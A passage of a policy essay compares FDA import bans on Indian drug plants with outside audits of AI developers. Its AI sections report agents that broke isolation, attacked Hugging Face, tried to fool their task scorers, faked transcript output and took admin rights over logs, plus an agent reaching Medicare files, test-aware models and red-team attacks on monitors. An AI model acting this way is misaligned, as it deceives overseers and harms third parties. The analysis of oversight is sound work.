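An import alert shifts the burden of proof to the importer. Officials normally need some sign that a particular shipment is adulterated before they can refuse it, but under an alert they can refuse any later shipment based on the findings at the plant, unless the importer shows that the plant has fixed the problem. A clean laboratory test of the shipment would probably not be enough, because the charge concerns the plant's methods and controls.

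To get off the list, a company has to convince the FDA that its future shipments will comply. The FDA's *Removal from DWPE Under Import Alert* (DWPE means detention without physical examination) suggests explaining how the problem arose, how the company fixed it and how it will prevent a recurrence. Supporting evidence might include a third-party audit or five clean shipments. The shipments must reflect normal trade. In one FDA example, a firm that usually sends 100 pails every other week would be unlikely to satisfy the agency by sending five pails a day until it had enough clean results.

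If a plant on import alert has also had a warning letter, the FDA will generally inspect it again before removing it from the list. This is stricter than the practice GAO described in 2008, when the FDA mostly accepted written evidence of corrections. The timing of a plant's removal therefore depends partly on when the FDA has investigators available.

The FDA sets no time limit on import bans, and some last many years. It put Sun Pharma's plant at Karkhadi, in the Indian state of Gujarat, on its import alert list in March 2014, and the plant was still on the list in June 2026. In August 2025, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica listed 17 companies whose banned plants had received exemptions. The FDA had lifted the bans on seven of them. One of the other ten, Wockhardt, was already under import bans in 2013 and announced in July 2025 that it would stop making generics for the US market.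 Neither these cases nor the FDA's current list gives a reliable average for how long bans last. The cases include only companies with exemptions, and plants with longer bans are more likely to be on the list at any given time.

### Drugs the FDA lets through

In June 2025, ProPublica reported that since 2013 the FDA had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from bans on more than 20 foreign factories, nearly all in India. The agency said it kept no comprehensive list, so reporters compiled one from hundreds of old import alerts. ProPublica counted a drug again for each factory that made it, and counted tablets and injections separately, so the total overstates the number of different medicines, though the list may also miss some exemptions. One of the exempted manufacturers was Zhejiang Hisun, the Chinese company that had deleted test results from its computers.

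The exemptions followed a severe drug shortage. By 2010, more than 200 critical drugs were in short supply in the United States, partly because FDA enforcement abroad had temporarily shut some production lines. Congress criticised the agency. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug center, had the small team responsible for shortages report directly to her deputy, and the team began to advise on penalties. Sometimes it looked for other manufacturers to make more of a drug. When it concluded that they could not make enough, the FDA exempted the drug from the import ban. The agency withdraws an exemption once it no longer fears a shortage.

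### Sun Pharma's Halol plant

Sun Pharma is one of the largest suppliers of generic drugs to the United States. Its flagship plant for that market was at Halol, also in Gujarat. ProPublica traced the plant's history using inspection reports and the company's letters to the FDA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | Inspectors find no procedures to prevent contamination of sterile drugs, and a leaking ceiling |
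| December 2015 | An FDA warning letter declares the plant's drugs adulterated |
| 2016 to August 2018 | Inspectors find more problems on three visits |
| December 2018 | Inspectors note that Sun has corrected earlier problems |
| June and December 2019 | Inspectors find more problems with injectable drugs |
| April to May 2022 | Inspectors find serious problems on an unannounced visit |
| December 2022 | The FDA places the plant under an import alert but exempts 14 drugs |
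| June 2025 | Inspectors find similar problems on their first visit since the ban |

Sun's response to the early findings shows that a plant can correct the problems inspectors list without getting its production under control. By February 2015, Sun said it had made more than 120 fixes, and it later pledged to spend $218 million on the plant. Some of the work evidently helped, since inspectors found in December 2018 that earlier problems had been corrected. But a month later, Sun recalled 135,000 vials of vecuronium, a muscle relaxant used in surgery, because of glass particles.

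The FDA held an urgent call with Sun after the December 2019 inspection. The agency's shortage team also contacted the company to make sure it would keep making the cancer drug doxorubicin. According to ProPublica, the team that oversaw the plant's inspections knew the plant best, but the FDA left it out of a series of important discussions with Sun.

In 2022, three investigators arrived unannounced and stayed for two weeks. They found what appeared to be metal shavings on equipment, and water leaking near areas where the plant made sterile drugs. Records showed that Sun had shipped vials with "blackish" contamination to the United States.

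Seven months later, the FDA told Sun that officials could refuse all drugs from Halol except 14 that were medically necessary and had "shortage implications". One of the 14 was vecuronium, which Sun had recalled less than four years earlier.

The FDA did not return for two and a half years, until June 2025. Inspectors then found that the plant had not investigated the source of bacteria in test vials, and that damaged equipment had contaminated drugs with metal particles. Liquid was again dripping through the ceiling. ProPublica reported, citing a person familiar with the findings, that some of the concerns involved drugs still exempt from the ban. Five drugs were exempt at the time, including vecuronium. By June 2026 the plant was still on the list, and only one exemption remained, for an injectable form of doxorubicin.

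A senior FDA employee told ProPublica that it was hard to tell whether Sun was hiding problems or didn't know how to make the drugs properly. If Sun lacked the skill, a harsher penalty might not have improved the plant, but a full ban would still have kept its drugs from patients.

### Intas and cisplatin

Intas Pharmaceuticals has two banned plants near Ahmedabad, also in Gujarat. FDA investigators visited one of them from November 22 to December 2, 2022, and described a "cascade of failure". Employees had torn up records, and an analyst had poured acid into a bin of them. According to PharmaLive's *Intas Pharmaceuticals hit with another FDA warning letter, put on import alert*, management did not immediately investigate when it learned of this.

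The Intas plant made cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug used against several common cancers. US hospitals were already short of it when the FDA placed the plant under an import alert on June 1, 2023. The next day, the FDA wrote to Intas exempting 25 drugs, including cisplatin and a related drug, carboplatin. The letter also set terms for batches "on hold or pending distribution", which suggests that supply had been disrupted before the alert. A serious inspection finding can therefore contribute to a shortage even if the regulator never imposes a sanction.

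Inspectors reported that staff at the second plant "routinely manipulated" records to hide particles in drugs. The FDA banned that plant in November 2023, again with exemptions. USP, an organisation that sets quality standards for medicines, found that the plant made 94 drug products and was not the sole US supplier of any of them. A drug can still be hard to replace if the other manufacturers lack spare capacity.

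The FDA granted more than 50 exemptions across the two plants. ProPublica counted 24 still in force in mid-2025, and the FDA's June 2026 list shows about a dozen, still including cisplatin three years after the ban.

The FDA has since found altered records at a third Intas plant, in Dehradun. *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 721151* (2026), a warning letter the FDA sent in March, reports that a quality employee had asked a software vendor to change electronic production records. One change replaced the identification number of the worker who had dispensed a material, and the audit trail did not record it. The FDA warned that it might refuse the plant's drugs, but it also asked Intas to contact its shortage staff before doing anything likely to disrupt supply. Intas could see from this request that the agency was worried about losing the drugs.

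### Whether the safeguards are adequate

The FDA defends the exemptions on the grounds that patients would otherwise go without necessary drugs, and that exempted drugs undergo extra checks. Woodcock told ProPublica that without exemptions the agency might have had to turn to a "totally unknown manufacturer". A former official involved in the decisions argued that an exempted drug had only a tiny chance of being unsafe or ineffective, because the plant tested it more often and outsiders reviewed the work. For a patient who needs cisplatin, a small risk of a bad batch may well be better than no treatment.

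The strength of the checks varied between the two companies:

| | Sun, December 2022 | Intas, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the checks | Recommended | Conditions |
| Outside review of batch records | Every lot, within 15 days of the plant approving it | Every batch, up to 45 days after Intas released it |
| Triplicate testing | Every imported lot | Batches already made and awaiting distribution, at an independent laboratory |
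| Batch with an unexpected test result | Sun must hold it until the outside review is complete | Intas must notify the FDA before releasing it |

Under the Intas terms, a drug could reach patients before anyone outside the company had reviewed its records. If the reviewer later found a significant concern, Intas had three working days to report it to the FDA.

The reviewers also depended on the companies, which hired them much as the polluting plants in the Gujarat audit trial had hired their own auditors under the old system. The FDA had found records at both Intas and Sun unreliable, and an outside reviewer would have to work partly from such records. Triplicate testing helps, but it cannot make up for unreliable production records.

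The agency could have tested the drugs itself. It told ProPublica it used a "risk-based approach" but would not identify the drugs it had tested or give the results. Woodcock said testing was expensive and budgets were tight, but acknowledged that regular testing would have increased confidence in the exempted drugs. The European Union requires quality checks within its borders for drugs made in India and China, so routine testing is feasible.

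There is no good evidence of how much harm the exempted drugs caused. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints, submitted after the exemptions began, about exempted drugs from Halol and the two Intas plants. The complaints mentioned about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. As usual with such complaints, it is uncertain whether the drugs were the cause. There are also no figures for how many patients were treated, and no comparison with the same drugs from other manufacturers. The FDA could have used its own database to make that comparison, but Woodcock and others said the agency did not actively look for patterns of harm among the exempted drugs.

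The agency also disclosed little about the exemptions. A 2012 law requires it to report to Congress each year on how it relaxes its rules to prevent shortages. According to ProPublica, the FDA first mentioned the import exemptions in its 2024 report, in a single footnote. Woodcock said she had raised the practice in closed meetings with congressional staff and saw no need to tell the public because the agency believed the drugs were safe. The exempted drugs appeared in the published import alerts, but doctors and patients were unlikely to look there. Secrecy was probably the least defensible part of the policy, since a hospital that knew a drug came from a banned plant could have chosen another supplier where one existed.

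Later in 2025, Senators Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's aging committee, wrote to the FDA commissioner. ProPublica reports that they asked the agency to tell them by mid-October how it defines a shortage, which drugs it had exempted since 2020, and what share of the market each one held. The market shares would help outsiders judge which exemptions were necessary.

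The lists for Halol and the Intas plants had become much shorter by June 2026. The senators' pressure may have contributed, or other manufacturers may have increased production enough to remove the risk of a shortage.

### Dependence as the limit on a ban

The FDA has moved faster and made fewer exceptions where it had less reason to fear a shortage. It placed Global Pharma, the Indian maker of the contaminated eye drops, under an import alert on January 3, 2023, within weeks of starting its investigation, and exempted none of its drugs. By contrast, Halol could keep exporting for eight years after its first alarming inspection. The harm to patients from the eye drops probably explains much of the difference.

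Karkhadi is a closer comparison because Sun owns both it and Halol. *Sun down on latest Indian US FDA import alert* (Stanton, 2014) reported that when the FDA banned imports from Karkhadi, which made antibiotics, Sun said the ban was unlikely to cause US shortages. The FDA's June 2026 list still covers all of the plant's human drugs without exemption. The violations at the two plants may have differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But in its letters to Sun and Intas, the FDA gave the risk of shortage as the reason for their exemptions, so there is little doubt that US dependence on a plant's drugs affects the penalty.

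A ban is credible only if the country imposing it can do without the product. In the compliance condition, dependence on the product lowers s, the chance that a finding makes the plant lose its US market. If exemptions reduced s from the worked example's 0.6 to below about 0.4, cheating would be profitable even for the Indian plant facing unannounced inspections. Delay has a similar effect, because a plant that expects years of warnings before a ban can keep selling during those years.

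A plant's managers can often predict whether its drugs will be exempted, since they know which ones have few other suppliers. Patrick Stone, a former FDA inspector, told ProPublica that a company with a big enough market share gets leeway. The threat of an import alert is therefore weakest for the plants whose failure would affect the most patients.

A ban also has little force when the company does not depend on sales to the country imposing it. In June 2026, the FDA issued an import alert for a plant owned by Dabur, an Indian consumer goods company, after inspectors found falsified manufacturing records. Business Standard's *US drug regulator issues import alert for drugs* (2026) reports that Dabur said the action had no financial or operational impact. Companies have reason to play down bad news, but a business that sells mainly at home may well have little reason to make expensive changes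 for a small export market.

Regulators can limit dependence on a supplier before they need to ban it. ProPublica found that the FDA had approved more than 250 generic drugs from Sun since the late 2000s, even as inspectors reported violations at its plants. Woodcock said the agency feared lawsuits if it turned down companies because of their past behaviour. Withholding new approvals from a plant with unresolved violations would take nothing away from current patients, and the FDA already threatens to do this in its warning letters. A government could do the same with a foreign AI service by restricting new uses before domestic businesses came to rely on it.

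## What auditors of AI developers have been able to see

FDA investigators get into foreign plants because the agency can bar a plant's drugs from the US market. The outsiders who have examined AI developers so far could make no comparable threat, and saw only what a developer had published or agreed to show. Their experience is still relevant to the FDA's main difficulties abroad, which are advance notice, unreliable records, dependence on the plant's own people and a shortage of investigators.

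How much these difficulties matter depends on the kind of access an auditor has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, such as its parameters. Outside-the-box access covers how the developer built and deployed the model, including code, training data and internal test results. GMP inspections rely mostly on the equivalent of outside-the-box access.

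*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a check of a developer's claims and practices that draws on non-public information. Much of what people call AI auditing does not meet this definition. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception.

### Testing a model without the developer's help

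A government can download an open-weight model and test it without asking permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Chinese models this way in 2025 and 2026. CAISI reported in 2025 that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks than agents built on US models.

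These tests avoid the problem of advance notice entirely, since the developer has already released the files and cannot alter them beforehand. A second laboratory can repeat the work on an identical copy. But like tests of a drug at the port, these tests reveal very little about the developer's conduct.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* observed that the system card for DeepSeek's v3.2 model (the document a developer publishes to describe a model) did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders had no way to find out. An auditor with access to the company's internal test records could probably have found out quickly.

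Auditors also cannot download a model that a developer keeps for its own use. The model most involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was internal to OpenAI, so tests of OpenAI's public models could have missed the danger.

### Tests before release

Some developers give outsiders early access to a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with both bodies. Under the UK agreement, a government examines a foreign developer's model with the developer's consent. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access from OpenAI helped CAISI understand how the system fitted together. CAISI found two flaws that it at first thought an attacker could not exploit. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and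 the resulting attack worked about half the time.

The terms of such tests can be narrow. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. METR had 10 business days of access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and ran five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR stated that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in Anthropic's own policies.

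An FDA surveillance inspection examines a plant's manufacturing controls, whereas most tests of AI models before release measure what a model can do. Both are useful, but two capable models could get the same capability score even if one had strong safeguards and the other had weak ones.

Testers sometimes examine safeguards directly. AISI found a way around the protections on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. Transformer objected that outsiders had to take the company's word for it. In the early 2000s, the FDA likewise accepted most foreign plants' corrections based on documents the plants supplied.

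Good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the test settings. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, so auditors may not see a model's ordinary behaviour even if they give the company no notice.

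A few evaluators have examined more than models about to be released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises that tested a developer's controls. One staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and a pair from METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Of the work done before the embedded programs, these exercises come closest to a GMP inspection because they checked whether a safeguard inside the company worked.

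### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when many of them found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders then learned on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them.

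Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher began a planned two-day visit to OpenAI on July 29. OpenAI had invited them and agreed the dates with them, so the visit was not a surprise. Advance notice may not have mattered much, since Hugging Face had already cut the agents off on July 13 and OpenAI could hardly deny the attack. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, which brought the total to six days.

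The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, the team worked from about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule that should have caught every agent using the main message board. Together, the two sets held about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

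To test whether the larger set was complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had the vast majority of the relevant activity. Any auditor can use this check when a company supplies two sets of records that should match. Investigators at Aarti Drugs did something similar when they compared production records and found one employee recorded as being in two places at the same time.

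The agents had faked output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes METR noticed were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents gained administrator rights over the system hosting the message board by July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the board for investigators. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, but could not rule it out.

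Drug inspectors worry about staff who shred documents or switch off an audit trail. An auditor of an AI developer has to consider that the product itself might tamper with its own records, possibly without anyone at the company knowing, so the logs may be unreliable even if the managers are honest.

METR also depended on OpenAI to interpret its data. It could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It spoke with nine of the company's researchers to understand how they had assembled the datasets. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so METR could not question it.

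The volume of text also made METR depend on OpenAI for the analysis. Transcripts often contained many millions of tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, which average about three-quarters of a word. If the average transcript were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read each one and more than 30 working years to read them all. METR therefore used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to have AI agents do much of the work. It relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although other copies of Sol had taken part in the incident. This is similar to an FDA inspection in which the plant supplies the translator. METR warned that its AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and that their work was hard to check.

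METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, most of them about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened before, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. These topics make up much of what a regulator would want to know. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

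OpenAI could also redact non-public information. It limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR said that, apart from redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR took no fee, which removed one of the incentives that corrupted the old audit system in Gujarat, but another remained. METR acknowledged that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it was aware that a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to be accommodating that an FDA investigator doesn't have.

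### The Medicare files

The Hugging Face attack prompted a wave of disclosures about other incidents, including one involving an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is the clearest example so far of a government dealing with a foreign AI developer after an incident.

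In June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to non-public Medicare files. OpenAI was aware of it in August. The Australian government learned of it on September 10, about three months after the access and between ten days and six weeks after OpenAI knew. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

Australia was in a weaker position than the FDA had been in the heparin case. The FDA could look for contaminated heparin in the United States, where doctors were reporting reactions and companies had stored samples. Medicare's access logs might show that someone had opened a file, but the records showing what the agent was trying to do, and whether it had done the same elsewhere, belonged to a company in California. Those holding a hearing can question the company, but they need someone who can read the underlying records to check its answers.

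Routine audits might not have caught the access either, because a large developer runs so many agents. An auditor with continuing access to OpenAI's incident reports could have seen this one in August, and Australia would have learned of it sooner if there had been a duty to pass such reports on.

### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The first such team has started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools.

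Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The lowest tier does limited reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and needs no approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic's employees may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on similar risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

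These terms came after some resistance. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the published terms:

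| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Stated length or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
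| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developer intends.

Under these terms, assessors can see much less than an employee can. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that some can speak only to approved staff. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In effect, OpenAI gets notice of each new line of inquiry even though the assessors are already inside the company. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects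 to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which is a useful safeguard because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

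Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, and thezvi writes that the stated reason was improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. All three have since criticised the new program as a retreat from Altman's promise. The firings may have been justified, but other staff could reasonably take them as a warning. At Ranbaxy, the FDA learned where to look because an insider was willing to talk.

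The narrow scope is a bigger departure from the FDA's model. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An FDA inspection with the same limits might examine one production line in depth without checking whether the plant followed its written procedures.

Anthropic's program raises a different concern about independence. The company first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for that work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. METR, which NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly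 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes as funded by donations, avoids this problem, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.

### What deep access revealed, and what the public could check

METR was meanwhile doing a separate study at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Over about 11 weeks, it analysed internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

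METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the same access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The review thus assessed where a company stood against its own rule, which METR's 10-day test of Opus 5.5 had expressly left out.

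According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic allowed METR to state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about.

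McCandlish's argument has some merit, because a description of how to speed up AI research is more useful to a rival than a list of leaks in a drug plant's ceiling. The argument also serves the company's commercial interests. A regulator could resolve part of the conflict by receiving the full report in confidence while the public gets the redacted one. A foreign regulator would be harder to satisfy, because the developer, and perhaps its home government, might see it as a rival's ally.

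### The AI counterpart of a batch record

A drug plant keeps a batch record of each step in making a particular lot, but no single document does the same for an AI model. An auditor would have to put the history together from several kinds of record:

| Record | Nearest equivalent in a drug plant | What outsiders have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, code and logs | Batch production record | OpenAI has promised its assessors selected parts |
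| Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training | Stored samples | OpenAI has promised selected ones to METR and Apollo |
| Results of internal safety tests | Laboratory test data | OpenAI has promised relevant results to Apollo and Transluce |
| Logs and transcripts of deployed agents | Camera footage and equipment logs | METR read about 1,300 transcripts from one incident |
| Incident reports | Complaint and deviation files | Whatever the developer discloses, with details from occasional investigations |

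The developer holds the originals of all of these. A cloud provider may have some usage data, and a company that an agent attacked has its own server logs, but neither can explain how the developer trained the model. A government that has downloaded the published weights of a Chinese model still lacks almost everything in the table.

Incident reports may be the best place to begin, because an auditor can use them to decide which other records to request. There also appear to be many of them. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet, but METR's August investigation covered only one of the alleged incidents.

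Complete logs are not enough if agents can rewrite them. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. An auditor should therefore check who and what can write to a log before relying on it. The FDA similarly asks whether a laboratory's audit trail is switched on.

### How many auditors it would take

Placing two resident evaluators at each of ten frontier developers worldwide would take 20 people, about as many as the 21 posts in the FDA's dedicated foreign drug cadre. That is a tiny workforce for a government, although the FDA has struggled to keep even its small foreign teams filled.

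Two people per developer may well be too few. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo alone plans six at OpenAI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that even six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six per developer would bring the total to 60, still far fewer than the roughly 230 posts in the FDA's general pool.

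The difficulty is finding 60 people who can do the work. METR had only 20 employees when TIME profiled it in early 2024 in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Funding has since become easier to find, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But developers want the same specialists, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion.

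Confidentiality rules would worsen the shortage of evaluators. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A regulator would then need a separate team for each developer. An FDA investigator can visit several competing drug plants in a year and learn what good practice looks like by comparing them, but an AI evaluator confined to one company could not make such comparisons.

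At present, developers' consent probably limits audits more than the number of auditors does. A law that compelled access could quickly make the number of auditors the tighter limit. Before then, a regulator could start training its staff by placing them, with the developer's agreement, in the audit teams that developers already admit.

### Whether audits can keep up

A critic of the FDA comparison could argue that AI systems change too fast for periodic inspections. A drug plant may make the same tablet for ten years, but an AI developer may replace its leading model within months. METR's review of Anthropic's July 15 models came out on November 5, about 16 weeks later, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 5.5.

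The natural response is to station evaluators inside the company. A resident evaluator can examine a model during training and see an incident report when someone files it, without waiting for the next inspection. That would have helped most in a case like Medicare, where the important fact stayed inside the company for days or weeks.

But residence works only if the evaluator stays. Six weeks at OpenAI, or even four months, is closer to a long inspection than a permanent post, and the company may train its next model after the team has left. Residents also need time to analyse what they see and negotiate redactions, so their public findings can still arrive late. They would need the authority to alert a regulator at once, before the report is ready.

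The objection is also weaker for procedures than for models. The FDA applies the same GMP rules to plants that make very different drugs, because it checks matters such as whether staff keep original data and investigate failed tests. Similarly, a developer's rules for protecting model weights or approving a release can stay the same through several generations of models. Inspectors could check whether the developer follows those rules during periodic visits, some unannounced, which would leave the scarce resident evaluators free to study the models.

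## Whether loss of a market would make an AI developer abroad accept audits

A government's threat to close its market will lead to audits of an AI developer abroad only if the government can keep the product out and is willing to go without it. Losing the sales must also matter to the developer, and the developer's home government must let the auditors work. Each condition is harder to meet for AI than for drugs, though all of them are nearly met for some developers.

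### What a government can block

Most commercial AI models run on the developer's computers, and customers reach them over the internet. A government can order app stores to remove the app, internet providers to block the website and banks to stop payments. Some people will get around the block with software that makes them appear to be in another country. Large companies are less likely to risk it, so a block that some people evade could still cost the developer most of its sales in the country that imposed it.

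Open weights are much harder to block. An import alert works because a drug plant has to keep shipping drugs, but a model's weights need to cross the border only once. A government could ban domestic cloud companies from running the model, but the developer usually earns nothing from copies that other people run, so the ban would mainly hurt local businesses.

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and by the end of the month both Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their cloud services. A government that objected to DeepSeek's app could still find an American company selling access to the same model.

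A regulator therefore has the most influence over an open-weight developer before the developer publishes its model's weights. Afterwards, the regulator can only threaten the developer's other business, such as its hosted service or its next release.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The closest thing to an import alert for AI so far comes from privacy law. On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where it came from and whether they stored it in China. It also asked about their training data and gave them 20 days to answer.

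The app disappeared from Italian app stores almost at once. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely unsatisfactory and on January 30 ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data.

Despite the order, Italians could still reach the chatbot through a browser. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a separate case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that the chatbot could make things up. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek had therefore begun negotiating with one Italian regulator within a year of telling another that it did not operate in the country. The Garante's order had no end date and was still in force at the end of 2025, but its status since then is unclear.

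DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission sent it questions at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On February 15, it suspended new downloads on the commission's advice, though existing users could keep using the app.

In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. This included the text of users' prompts, sent to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean stores on April 28, about ten weeks after leaving them.

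The Korean case is modest evidence that a developer will answer questions and change its conduct to get back into a market. It is weaker evidence that a developer would accept audits, because neither regulator asked to enter DeepSeek's offices or see its safety tests. The Korean commission could detect some of the data transfers by examining the app's traffic from Korea, but an app's traffic doesn't reveal how the company trained its model.

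OpenAI had faced a similar order from the Garante in March 2023. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI may have complied sooner than DeepSeek because it was selling subscriptions and hoped to build a business in Europe, while DeepSeek was giving its app away. But Korea's economy is smaller than Italy's, so market size cannot explain why DeepSeek treated the two countries differently. The Korean commission relied on advice and a voluntary suspension, which may have helped.

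### How much the market is worth to the developer

A developer that cares only about money should accept a yearly audit if

q × b × M > A

where:

- q is the chance that the government would impose a ban for refusal and keep it in place;
- b is the share of the developer's profit in that market that a ban would remove;
- M is the developer's yearly profit there;
- A is the yearly cost of the audit, including the risk that secrets leak.

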